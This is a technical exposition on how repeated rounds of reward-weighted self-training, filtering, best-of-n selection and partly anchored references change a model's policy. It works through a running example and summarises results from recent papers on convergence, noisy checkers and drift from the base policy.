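In the running example, the bound is far from tight. It allows a gap of 0.92 after five rounds and 0.46 after ten, while the true gaps are 0.065 and 0.0004. Once C and D dominate, most of the remaining probability is on B, and B's odds relative to C and D fall by a factor of 2.7 each round. The gap then shrinks exponentially rather than in proportion to 1/k.

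The bound also has to cover less favourable rewards. Suppose there are two answers, and the better one has a base probability of 0.01 and a reward advantage of log(99)/k. After k rounds at β = 1, the two are equally likely, so the expected reward is log(99)/(2k) below that of the better answer, about half of what the bound allows. For any planned number of rounds, some reward difference is small enough to leave the worse answer with substantial probability, yet large enough to matter. A much better guarantee would need an assumption about how far the rewards of the best answers exceed those of the next best.

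Exact rounds also never make the best answers rarer, because each round multiplies a top-scoring answer's probability by the largest weight divided by the average weight, and this ratio is at least 1. The coverage number therefore never gets worse, though the probability of a mediocre answer such as B can rise and fall.

In the ideal case, these guarantees are no better for a moving prior than for a fixed one. A single exact round at β/k from the original prior produces the same policy as k exact rounds at β with a moving prior, so the reward gap and coverage are the same.

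### The parallel with data cloning

Statisticians use this kind of repetition deliberately. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution of an unknown parameter θ is proportional to its prior times the likelihood L(θ), the probability of the observed data if θ is the true value. Wheeler, Abkemeier and Ionides (2025), in *Iterating marginalized Bayes maps for likelihood maximization*, show that if each posterior becomes the next prior and the data stay the same, the distribution after m updates is proportional to the original prior times L(θ) to the power m. As m grows, the distribution collapses to a single point, the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the value of θ that makes the data most probable and does not depend on the prior.

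The method is called data cloning because it treats the data as if m independent experiments had all produced the same result. Picchini and Anderson (2015), in *Approximate maximum likelihood estimation using data-cloning ABC*, trace the idea to a 1993 paper by Robert and the name to a 2007 paper by Lele and colleagues. For some complicated models, it is easier to draw samples from a posterior than to maximise the likelihood directly, and cloning lets researchers use posterior-sampling software to find the maximum.

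In self-training, answers take the place of parameter values. One round of reweighting gives the posterior that Korbak and colleagues describe. After many rounds, the result is the top-scoring answer, which corresponds to the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Repeatedly counting the same data makes the posterior look more certain than the data justify. If a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses and the prior treats all biases as equally likely, the posterior for the probability of heads has a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.13. With 100 copies of the data, the mean is 0.6996, very close to the maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.7, and the standard deviation falls to 0.014, although there are still only ten real tosses. Picchini and Anderson show that, when the number of copies is large, multiplying the posterior variance by that number recovers the variance of the estimate. Here that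 gives a standard deviation of 0.145, the usual figure for ten tosses.

A policy's probabilities after many rounds likewise don't measure how confident anyone should be that the favored answers deserve their rewards. In the running example, the chance of getting C or D rises from 0.26 after two rounds to 0.94 after five because the developer applied the same scores three more times, which added no information about which answers are good.

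Users of data cloning want to eliminate the prior's influence, but developers using self-training usually want to keep some of it, because most of the model's ability to write sensible text comes from the base policy. The number of rounds therefore needs to be chosen as carefully as β, rather than set as high as the budget allows. In both fields, repetition removes the prior's influence only where the likelihoods differ. If two parameter values explain the data equally well, cloning preserves their prior odds, just as repeated rounds preserve the odds between C and D.

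The powers add up only if each update only multiplies and rescales. Wheeler and colleagues ran into this limit when they fitted models to many related time series, such as measles cases in 20 British towns. While their improved algorithm processes one town's data, it breaks the statistical link between that town's parameters and those of the other towns. This works better in practice, but it makes the update nonlinear, so the cloning argument no longer proves that the algorithm converges. They offer guarantees for some special cases and simulations for the rest. Similar complications arise in self-training when the weights are not exponential or the rounds are inexact.

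Work on data cloning also suggests a reason to take many rounds, even though one is enough in theory. A likelihood raised to a high power has sharp peaks with deep valleys between them, and a sampling program can get stuck on the wrong peak. Picchini and Anderson therefore recommend starting with a small number of clones and increasing it gradually. A moving prior does this automatically, since each round raises the power by one. In the running example, each round at β = 1 weights one answer at most 7.4 times as heavily as another. One round at β = 0.1 has the same target as ten such rounds, but its weights differ by a factor of up to 485 million.

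## Filters, best-of-n selection and other weights under repetition

The β/k rule is one case of a more general rule. Suppose each round multiplies every answer's probability by a weight w(y), which is zero or positive, and then rescales. If the weights stay the same from round to round, k rounds give

πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · w(y)ᵏ

The earlier induction still works, since each round adds one more factor of w. A single round from the base policy with weights w(y)ᵏ has the same target as k rounds with weights w(y), so fixed and moving priors remain interchangeable in the ideal case. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* that this requires training to reproduce the reweighted distribution exactly and the weights to stay unchanged between rounds. Loops that mix original data into each round follow a different formula, because they add a distribution as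 well as multiplying one.

If the weight is the raw reward, for example, k rounds weight an answer by rᵏ. In the running example, A disappears in the first round because its reward is zero, and the ratio of C's probability to B's doubles each round. Unlike with exponential weights, adding a constant to every reward changes the result. If every reward rises by 1, the weights become 1, 2, 3 and 3, so A remains and the ratio of C to B grows by a factor of only 1.5 per round.

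### Exact pass/fail filters

A pass/fail filter gives each answer a weight of one or zero. Raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so wᵏ = w and the process is complete after one exact round. In the running example, if only answers with a reward of 2 pass, one round moves the base policy to 0.8 for C and 0.2 for D, the same proportions they have to each other under the base policy. A second round would keep every sample and leave the policy unchanged. Exponential weights approach the same distribution only gradually.

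Exponential weights, exp(r/β), on the same pass/fail scores still give failing answers a weight of 1 when the reward is one for a pass and zero for a fail. Each round multiplies the odds of a pass by exp(1/β), so the probability of a pass approaches one but never reaches it.

Stricter filters in later rounds don't make repetition necessary either. An answer survives a series of rising thresholds only if it passes the highest one, so the developer could apply that threshold to the base policy's samples at the start. If later rounds with the same exact filter still improve a real model, the samples in earlier rounds must have missed some good answers, or training must have stopped short of its target.

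### Filters that make mistakes

Suppose a checker passes correct answers with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.1, independently each time. The average weights are then 0.9 and 0.1, so each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9, and four rounds multiply them by 6,561. If the base policy is right 1 per cent of the time, its accuracy rises to 8 per cent after one round, 45 per cent after two, 88 per cent after three and 98.5 per cent after four.

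A developer could reach the same target in one round by checking each of the base policy's samples four times and keeping only those that pass every time. This takes about 150 samples for each answer kept. Filtering over four rounds takes about nine samples per kept answer in the first round, six in the second and fewer than three in each of the last two, because each round samples from a better policy.

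The ratio of the pass rate for correct answers to the pass rate for wrong ones determines how fast a filter works. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning by gradient steps instead, and finds that wrong answers die out if J, the first rate minus the second, is positive and take over if it is negative. The ratio is above one exactly when J is positive, so filters and gradient steps have the same threshold, but J is a poor guide to a filter's speed. For example, J is 0.3 when a filter passes 0.35 of correct answers and 0.05 of wrong ones, and also when it passes 0.95 and 0.65. Four rounds of filtering multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2,401 in the first case and by less than 5 in the second. Accepting wrong answers therefore slows a filter much more than rejecting correct ones does.

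*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports a milder version of this asymmetry in code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues. With J at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 for an error-free checker. The survey also gives error rates for real checkers on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. If the judge's errors were independent, filtering with it would multiply the odds that a retained answer is correct by about 2.5 per round, or about 39 over four rounds.

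Independence is a strong assumption, because many checkers repeat their mistakes. Suppose the average pass rates are still 0.9 for correct answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, but one wrong answer in nine passes with probability 0.9 and the others never pass. The first round raises accuracy from 1 to 8 per cent, as before. Accuracy then stays at 8 per cent, because every surviving wrong answer passes as often as a correct one.

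The formula wᵏ still holds for each answer here, but not for wrong answers as a category. The average of wᵏ over a category is at least the kth power of the average w, and it can be far larger. A forecast from average pass rates will therefore tend to underestimate how many wrong answers survive.

Guan and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated robot arm. In each round, a controller made 100 attempts to place a cube, a vision-language model judged them from an image, and the controller was refitted to the accepted attempts. In one setting, average pass rates from earlier tests predicted that 0.34 per cent of the final attempts would be failures of the kinds the judge tended to miss, but 16.0 per cent were. In the earlier tests, the judge had accepted these failures 45 per cent as often as real successes, but that ratio was 82 per cent on the loop's first attempts and 97 per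 cent by round 4.

The camera angle helps explain why one average was misleading. From the view used in that setting, the judge accepted all 160 test images in which the gripper still held the cube below the tray's rim, but only 85 of 160 in which it held the cube above the rim. Selection was only one cause. The pass rate had already risen before any training, and the controller could represent only a restricted family of behaviours, so it couldn't match the filtered attempts exactly.

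When language models are trained with a flawed checker, the wrong outputs it accepts can persist or even take over. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training with software tests that let some bugs through. In two of three model families, the share of wrong programs that passed stayed flat, as one would expect if the tests kept accepting the same bugs. In the third family it fell. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that moderate random errors mostly delayed learning on arithmetic problems, while a checker that accepted any output containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to nearly zero. An exact filter would not have changed the odds of such outputs relative to correct answers to the same problem, so reweighting alone probably doesn't explain that collapse.

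### When success depends partly on luck

A language model controls everything in an answer it writes, but an agent that uses tools or moves a robot only partly controls what happens, so the same actions can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If a developer keeps the successful runs and trains the agent to imitate them, the agent learns the actions but can't reproduce the luck that helped some of those runs succeed.

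Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this procedure under the name success conditioning. Let Q₀(s, a) be the chance of eventual success if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows the base policy. Let V₀(s) be the average of this chance over the base policy's own choices of action. By Bayes' rule, imitating the successful runs gives

π₁(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · Q₀(s, a) / V₀(s)

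The procedure weights each action by its chance of success. Text generation fits the same formula, with each token as an action and the text so far as the situation. Adding a token can lead to only one new text, so the value of that text equals the Q of the token. Multiplying the formula over all the tokens in an answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the ordinary pass/fail filter, which finishes in one round.

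With random outcomes, the second round has new weights. The agent's later decisions have improved, so an early action may now have a better chance of success. After k rounds,

πₖ(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · Q₀(s, a) · Q₁(s, a) · … · Qₖ₋₁(s, a)

Suppose an agent chooses between two tools. The simple tool succeeds half the time. The complex tool succeeds 90 per cent of the time on its good setting and 10 per cent of the time on its bad one. The base policy chooses the tools equally often, but picks the good setting only a quarter of the time.

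| Rounds | Chance of choosing the complex tool | Success rate with the complex tool | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The agent at first chooses the complex tool less often because it uses the tool badly, then chooses it more often once it has learned the right setting. If the weights had stayed at 0.5 and 0.3, the chance of choosing the complex tool would have fallen to 0.11 after four rounds.

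This also distinguishes the fixed prior from the moving one. If the developer went back to the base policy's runs every time, the success rate would stay at 0.58. To reach the round-four policy in a single step, the developer would need to know the success rates of policies that training hasn't produced yet.

### How far one round of success conditioning goes

Russo proves that success conditioning solves an optimisation problem with a built-in limit on change. Among policies within a certain distance of the current one, it picks the policy with the largest estimated improvement, where the estimate ignores the effect of new actions on which situations arise later. The distance is the χ² divergence, the average squared proportional change in the actions' probabilities. The data set the limit through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

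action-influence = variance of Q across the policy's own actions / V²

In every situation, the action-influence equals both the χ² divergence between the new and old policies and the relative improvement from changing only that decision. In the example, Q for the choice of tool is 0.5 or 0.3, depending on the tool, and V is 0.4, so the action-influence is 0.01/0.16, or about 6 per cent. The overall success rate rises by much more, from 0.40 to 0.58, because the agent also gets better at choosing the setting. Russo proves that the true relative gain is never smaller than the action-influence.

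One exact round therefore can't reduce the success rate, but it may barely raise it. Russo's example has two options that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and a policy that chooses them equally often. After one round, the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1 per cent of the possible gain. If rounds are repeated, the odds of choosing the better option grow by 2 per cent per round, so the policy needs 230 rounds to choose it 99 per cent of the time.

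Developers sometimes speed this up by counting only runs that score above a high threshold as successes. Russo shows that this can increase the improvement up to a point, but a very high threshold favours volatile actions over good ones. In his simulation, one action's scores average 0.9 and vary little, while the others' average 0.5 and often land near zero or one. With a threshold of 0.98, the good action passes about 5 per cent of the time and the most volatile alternatives about 17 per cent. Repetition makes this mistake much worse, because the odds of a volatile action of this kind against the good one triple every round.

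A safer way to handle graded scores is to scale them to between zero and one, then label each run a success with probability equal to its score. The average success rate then equals the average score, so Russo's guarantee of improvement applies to the scores themselves.

### Convergence under repetition

Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning converges. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that, under mild conditions, it converges to the best performance possible with the actions that the initial policy could take. Each round raises the chance of success or leaves it unchanged, so V and Q approach limits. If some available action still had a higher Q than the policy's average, V, in the limit, its probability would grow by at least a fixed factor in every late round and eventually exceed one, which is impossible.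 The policy must therefore do as well as its best available action in every situation, which is the standard condition for an optimal policy.

This result was less new than Russo's question suggests. Štrupl and colleagues had shown in 2021 that reward-weighted regression uses the same update, with expected total reward in place of the chance of success, and that it converges to an optimal policy. Their proof covers both finite and continuous action sets. It assumes positive rewards, an initial policy that gives every action some probability, and a policy flexible enough to match each target exactly. They also ran the exact update on a small four-room maze from 100 random initial policies, and it converged smoothly to the best route.

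Štrupl and colleagues proved that, with finitely many situations and actions, the gap to the best policy eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but they did not establish when this begins. Brun and Sun add explicit limits on the number of rounds. Convergence can be slower with continuous actions.

For a single decision with known rewards between zero and one, let D be the initial probability of choosing a best action, and E the best reward divided by the second-best. Brun and Sun show that the gap is at most ε after

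log((1 − D)/(D · ε)) / log E rounds

If the rewards in the running example are halved to fit this scale, D = 0.01 and E = 2. The formula guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after 14 rounds, while the exact calculation shows that 9 are enough. When the two best rewards are nearly equal, log E is close to zero and the formula gives a very large number of rounds. A second limit, log(1/D)/ε rounds, then applies instead. It has the same form as the general guarantee for exponential weights.

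For longer tasks, the guarantee is much weaker. Brun and Sun consider tasks in which rewards count for less the later they arrive, and prove that the number of rounds needed to guarantee a gap of ε is at most proportional to 1/εᵖ, where p depends on the task. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent, and the base policy's best action in every situation is worth at least half the maximum, the simplest version of their formula gives a p of about 98. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would then take more than 10⁹⁸ rounds. This is a worst-case limit, and Brun and Sun note that typical tasks may converge much faster, but a developer can't use the theorem to decide how many rounds to run.

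### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. An answer's weight therefore depends on the other answers it is compared with. A mediocre answer is often the best of n samples from a weak policy but rarely the best from a strong one, so the weights change every round even though the rewards don't.

After one exact round of best-of-4, each sample from the new policy is distributed like the best of four samples from the old one. The best of four such samples is therefore distributed like the best of 16 original samples, and a third round gives the best of 64. In general, k exact rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-nᵏ from the base policy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on this rule.

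When best-of-n is repeated, the power to which its first-round weight is raised grows exponentially with the number of rounds, whereas with fixed weights it grows linearly. Let F₀(y) be the share of the base policy's samples that score no higher than y. If each individual answer is rare, best-of-n weights y by roughly F₀(y)ⁿ⁻¹. After the first round, the share of samples that score no higher than y falls to F₀(y)ⁿ, so the second round's weight is the first round's weight raised to the power n. For n = 4, the exponents of F₀ over three rounds are 3, 12 and 48, which add up to 63, the exponent for best-of-64. Sessa and colleagues express the same result as a temperature, with best-of-n corresponding to β = 1/(n − 1) when the reward is log F₀. Over three rounds of best-of-4, the effective temperature therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/63, while the β/k rule would give 1/9.

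In the running example, the combined probability of C and D starts at 0.01 and rises over four rounds to 0.04, 0.15, 0.47 and 0.92. If the developer breaks ties at random, C stays four times as likely as D.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the policy it samples is

log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 for best-of-4 and 3.17 for best-of-64. After three rounds of best-of-4, each moving the policy 0.64 from the previous one, the final policy is therefore 3.17 from the base policy, not 1.91, the sum of the three distances. For large k, each further round adds about log n to the distance from the base policy, or 1.39 for best-of-4.

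Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives an upper limit on the divergence. Many papers had treated it as exact. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, as with long texts. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the running example, the true divergence is 0.22 for best-of-4 and 2.75 for best-of-64.

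### Dividing rewards by their current spread

Some reinforcement-learning methods rescale rewards before using them. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method for training reasoning models, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average makes no difference to exact exponential reweighting, but dividing by the standard deviation does. If σⱼ is the standard deviation of the reward under πⱼ, then k exact rounds with rescaled rewards give

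πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp((r(y)/β) · (1/σ₀ + 1/σ₁ + … + 1/σₖ₋₁))

The policy moves along the same path as before, but at a different speed. In the running example at β = 1, the first four rescaled rounds are equivalent to 2.9, 1.4, 2.6 and 10.0 ordinary rounds. The fourth figure is so large because almost all the answers are good by then, so the spread has fallen to 0.1. After four rounds, the effective temperature is 0.06, compared with 0.25 without rescaling.

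Rad and colleagues derive the same effect for gradient steps with a checker that makes random errors. Correct answers receive an average rescaled reward J/σ higher than wrong ones, where J is the difference between the checker's pass rates for correct and wrong answers and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the checker passes 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, this advantage is 1.6 when half the answers are correct and rises towards 2.7 as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. It levels off because the checker still rejects a tenth of correct answers, so σ does not fall to zero.

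In their model, gradient steps also differ from exact reweighting when several answers are equally good. The answer that starts out most likely eventually takes over, even without sampling error, whereas exact reweighting would preserve the proportions among them.

Rescaling also gives each prompt its own effective temperature. Prompts whose answers nearly all succeed or nearly all fail have a small spread, so each round moves them further along the path than prompts with mixed results. Gupta and Joshi note that a variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which removes this difference.

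## References that move only part of the way

Several methods compromise between a reference that never moves and one that is reset to the latest policy every round. Training can penalise distance from both the base policy and the latest one, measure distance from a running average of past policies, or mix original data into each round's training set. All three slow the drift away from the base policy, but they have very different limits, and a running average never stops the drift.

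### Two penalties at once

Suppose a share a of the KL penalty pulls towards the base policy and the rest pulls towards the last policy. Each round then maximises

average reward − β · [a · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − a) · KL(π ‖ πₖ)]

The two penalties act like a single penalty whose reference averages the log-probabilities of the two policies, with weights a and 1 − a. The best policy is therefore

πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ π₀(y)ᵃ · πₖ(y)¹⁻ᵃ · exp(r(y)/β)

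If πₖ is the base policy times exp(λ · r), so that λ is its inverse effective temperature, the exponents of π₀ add up to one and the new policy has the same form. Only λ changes:

λ′ = (1 − a) · λ + 1/β

Starting from zero, λ equals (1 − (1 − a)ᵏ)/(aβ) after k rounds and levels off at 1/(aβ). With a = 0.1 and β = 1, λ is 4.1 after five rounds and 6.5 after ten, and its limit is 10. That limit is still high. In the running example, it gives the same policy that a fully moving prior reaches after ten rounds, in which A has almost no probability. With a = 0.5, the limit is 2, and A keeps a probability of 0.43.

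The policy converges to the fixed target at temperature aβ. The penalty for moving away from the last policy affects only how fast training gets there, because it is zero once the policy stops changing. Although the reference moves every round, the fixed objective, average reward − aβ · KL(π ‖ π₀), never falls. Keeping the last policy incurs no step penalty, so the best update changes the policy only if it raises this objective by at least as much as the penalty for the step.

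If the reward changes between rounds, the pull towards the base policy also makes earlier rewards count for less over time. With a fully moving prior, a reward keeps its full weight indefinitely. When a = 0.1, a reward from ten rounds ago has only 35 per cent of its original weight, and an accidental change in the ratio of C to D fades at the same rate.

### Anchors other than the base policy

Similar recursions appear in reinforcement learning outside language models, often with a different anchor. *FERPO* (2026) replaces the pull towards the base policy with a bonus for randomness, which amounts to a pull towards the uniform distribution. With fixed scores and exact updates, the exponent of the initial policy shrinks geometrically to zero, so the limit depends only on the scores, and C and D would end up equally likely. The uniform distribution would be a poor anchor for text, since almost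 all strings of tokens are gibberish.

*Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL penalty between a fixed anchor and the last policy, and adds a term that favours actions with low probability under the last policy. The limit then contains the anchor raised to a power below one. If the anchor gets a tenth of the penalty and the extra term has that same weight, the power is one half, and C's advantage over D shrinks from 4:1 to 2:1. As the extra term's weight approaches zero, the limiting temperature approaches aβ, as in the derivation above.

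*KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026), a control theory paper, studies a controller that varies its commands at random to learn how a system responds. Without any anchor, when each policy becomes the next reference unchanged, this variation dies out. Flattening each policy before using it as the reference prevents this. When the system is known, these updates also never make a single fixed objective worse.

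### Best-of-n with a pull towards the base policy

The same discount appears when the weights come from best-of-n selection. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, analyse a loop in which each new policy averages the log-probabilities of the best-of-n policy, the current policy and the base policy. Let Fₜ(y) be the share of samples from policy πₜ that score no higher than y. With the mixing rates that they choose, and up to a constant,

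log πₜ₊₁(y) = log π₀(y) + (a/β) · [log Fₜ(y) + (1 − a) · log Fₜ₋₁(y) + (1 − a)² · log Fₜ₋₂(y) + …]

Here a is the base policy's share of the average, and β sets the strength of the pull in the limit. The weights on past rounds shrink by a factor of 1 − a per round and add up to at most 1/β. Yang and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a policy that satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · F(y)^(1/β)

where F comes from the limiting policy itself. This policy is an equilibrium of a game in which each player earns the average log F of its answers against the other player's, minus β times its KL divergence from the base policy.

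The bound on the exponent 1/β limits the policy less than it seems to, because F also changes. In the running example, F(A) is the probability of A itself. As A becomes rarer, log F(A) falls, which makes A rarer still. At β = 0.1 this continues until, in the limit, the policy gives only C and D. For long texts, where each individual answer is rare, the limit when β is above 1 is the best of β/(β − 1) samples, which is best-of-2 at β = 2. When β is 1 or below, selection keeps getting sharper until only a few of the best answers are left.

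Yang and colleagues instead propose WIND (win rate dominance), which replaces log F with the win rate. This is the chance that an answer beats a sample from the current policy, counting a tie as half a win. It lies between zero and one, so the pull towards the base policy works as intended. At β = 0.1, the limit in the running example gives A a probability of 0.22, B 0.12, and C and D together 0.66. The exact algorithm also converges geometrically if its steps are small enough.

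Yang and colleagues prove that the two limits become nearly identical as β approaches zero. The limits were also close for β between 0.01 and 0.1 in a simulation with 100 answers per prompt, but the simulation used a uniform reference policy, so no bad answer started out more likely than a good one. In the running example, where A starts out far more likely than C, their bound applies only when β is below about 0.0005.

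### A reference that trails behind the policy

Another compromise is to let the reference follow the policy slowly, as a moving average. Suppose after each round the reference keeps a share η (the average's memory) of its own log-probabilities and takes the rest from the new policy.

If the reference has inverse temperature μ, a full round of training brings the policy to μ + 1/β. Averaging then moves the reference to

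μ′ = η · μ + (1 − η) · (μ + 1/β) = μ + (1 − η)/β

The reference therefore advances by the same amount every round, and the policy stays 1/β ahead of it. With a longer memory, the reference advances less each round but never stops. The table shows the policy's inverse effective temperature at β = 1.

| Round | Moving prior | Two penalties, a = 0.1 | Moving average, η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
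| 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 100.9 |

The moving average looks more cautious than the two penalties for the first 90 rounds. It then overtakes them and continues towards the same limit as a fully moving prior.

In practice, developers average the network's weights, because storing and averaging the log-probabilities of all possible answers is impossible. The two kinds of average agree if log-probabilities depend linearly on the weights, apart from rescaling. In a neural network, this linear relationship holds only roughly, and only while the two sets of weights are close.

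In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) report gains on reasoning and search tasks with such a reference and analyse the weights directly. They assume that the reward gradient and the policy's sensitivity to its weights stay nearly constant over a stretch of training. If the learning rate and the penalty are not too large, the lag between the current weights and their average then settles at a fixed size. The equations also imply that the weights still move by 1 − η times this settled lag at every step. So the stability condition that Zhang and Ba derive limits how far the policy can get from its recent average, but not from the base policy.

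### Mixing original data into each round

A developer can also leave the reference alone and change the training set. Suppose that a share s of each round's examples comes from the original data, or from the base policy, and the rest are reweighted answers from the latest policy. If the base policy matches the original data, exact training gives

πₖ₊₁(y) = s · π₀(y) + (1 − s) · πₖ(y) · w(y)/(average weight under πₖ)

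The second term can't be negative, so every answer keeps at least s times its base probability, regardless of the reward or the number of rounds. With s = 0.1, the probability of A can never fall below 0.09.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, derive the limit for fixed weights:

π(y) = s · π₀(y) / (1 − (1 − s) · w(y)/c)

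where c is the average weight under the limiting policy. With exponential weights at β = 1, the running example shows how much this differs from giving the base policy a tenth of the KL pull.

| Limit at β = 1 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two penalties, a = 0.1 | 0.0000002 | 0.0004 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Original data, s = 0.1 | 0.104 | 0.014 | 0.705 | 0.176 |

No single effective temperature describes the second row, because the policy's odds of A over B have hardly moved while its odds of C over A have moved a long way. The two-penalty rule lets a bad answer become extremely rare because it averages the logarithms of probabilities, whereas a mixed loop averages the probabilities themselves.

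The mixed loop keeps answers from disappearing, but it is much more sensitive to small differences in reward among the best answers. Suppose D earns 2.01 instead of 2. With two penalties, the limiting ratio of C to D falls only from 4 to about 3.6, because the inverse temperature never exceeds 10. With a tenth of original data, the limit becomes 0.08 for C and 0.80 for D. The original data supply so few examples of either answer that, over many rounds, even this small difference in reward determines which one dominates.

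### What the theorems guarantee

Most of the theory of mixed loops builds on Ferbach and colleagues' selection loop, in which users pick a favourite from K generated images. Their convergence proof for the loop without original data assumes a bounded reward, unlimited samples and a model flexible enough to match each round's training distribution exactly.

With original data, Ferbach and colleagues prove two things under the same idealised training. First, the average of exp(r) stays above its starting value by at least

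s² · (1 − s) · (K − 1)/K · (initial variance of exp(r)) / (largest exp(r))

This guarantee is very weak. In the running example with s = 0.1 and large K, the guaranteed gain is 0.0008, while the actual gain in the limit is 5.4. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound for large K that approaches 0.076 in this case, which is about a hundred times larger but still far below the actual gain.

The second result limits how far the model can move. Choosing among K outputs can multiply an output's probability by at most K in one round. If s is above (K − 1)/K, the original data outweigh this effect, and the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds

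log(s / (1 − K · (1 − s)))

For four candidates and s = 0.8, the bound is log 4, or about 1.39. The condition is strict because, with four candidates, more than three quarters of every training set must be original data.

Ferbach and colleagues did not prove that the mixed loop converges. Zhao and colleagues prove this for the same range of s, showing that each round multiplies the distance to a unique limit by at most K(1 − s). They leave open the case of smaller s with finitely many candidates. When K is effectively infinite, any positive s is enough for convergence, provided the original distribution gives the best outputs some probability and the weights stay above some positive minimum.

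Their model also allows users to differ in taste and choose inconsistently. For large K, only the average of exp(r plus the individual deviation) matters, so varied users have the same effect as a single user with suitably adjusted rewards. Zhao and colleagues prove that without original data, an arbitrarily small change in rewards can move the limit to entirely different outputs if the top rewards are nearly tied. With original data, the change in the limit shrinks to zero along with the change in rewards, but it can still be large for a reward change of only 0.01, as the example of C and D shows.

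### Experiments with image generators

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round, their generator produced 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 that a simulated user had selected. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the other classes nearly disappeared within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The class shares still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data were original images, the shares stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

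Wei and colleagues ran a similar test with users whose tastes drift towards what they see. Without original data, the class that users initially preferred took over. In one run this was aeroplanes, which passed 95 per cent by round 20, and in another it was cats. With 90 per cent original images, each class stayed near 10 per cent whichever one users initially preferred. They prove that a small enough share of generated data leads to a single equilibrium, but at this experiment's settings the proof requires a share below about one in ten billion. The experiment used one in ten, so it supports the conclusion well outside the range that the theorem covers.

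Another of their tests allows a rough check of the floor. They tracked four of the ten classes, all ones that users did not initially prefer. The original data was spread evenly over the ten classes, so when it made up half of the training images, the floor was 5 per cent per class. The four classes ended at 5.9 to 7.7 per cent. With 80 per cent original images, the floor was 8 per cent and they ended at 9.7 to 11.3 per cent.

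The original data pull the model towards their own distribution, which may not be what users want. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies a platform whose rival hires people to choose bad outputs. Each round then mixes selections from genuine users and attackers, who have different rewards. The genuine users' average exp(r) is still guaranteed to rise if their exp(r) is positively correlated with the attackers', but not if the correlation is negative.

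On CIFAR-10, simulated attackers who reversed a well-chosen 20 per cent of the preference labels drove the generator towards the classes that users liked least. Reversing the same share at random did much less damage. Adding original images to the attacked loop moved the class shares back towards those of the original data, but did not bring the model closer to users' preferences.

Training on original data also doesn't guarantee that selection helps when several models learn from one another. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that two such models converge if both train on enough original data. But it also proves that more selection by one model's users can make either model less aligned with its own users' preferences.

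## What each rule does with errors in the reward

Developers usually train on a proxy reward, such as a learned model's prediction of which answers people prefer. The proxy may agree with what the developers want on nearly every answer and be badly wrong on a few. Both rules reweight answers by the proxy alone, so a point of reward given in error raises an answer's probability as much as a correct one.

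### A guarantee that weakens every round

As shown earlier, one exact reweighting can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(R/β), where R is now the gap between the highest and lowest proxy rewards. The same limit applies to the total probability of a class of answers, such as all those that leak a password, because it holds for each answer in the class. A developer who knows that the base policy almost never does something can therefore bound how often the trained model will do it.

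With a moving prior, the limit after k rounds is exp(kR/β). Suppose R = 1, β = 0.5, and the base policy produces some bad outcome once in a million answers.

| Rounds | Largest possible factor | Highest possible probability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7 in a million |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04 per cent |
| 5 | 22,000 | 2 per cent |
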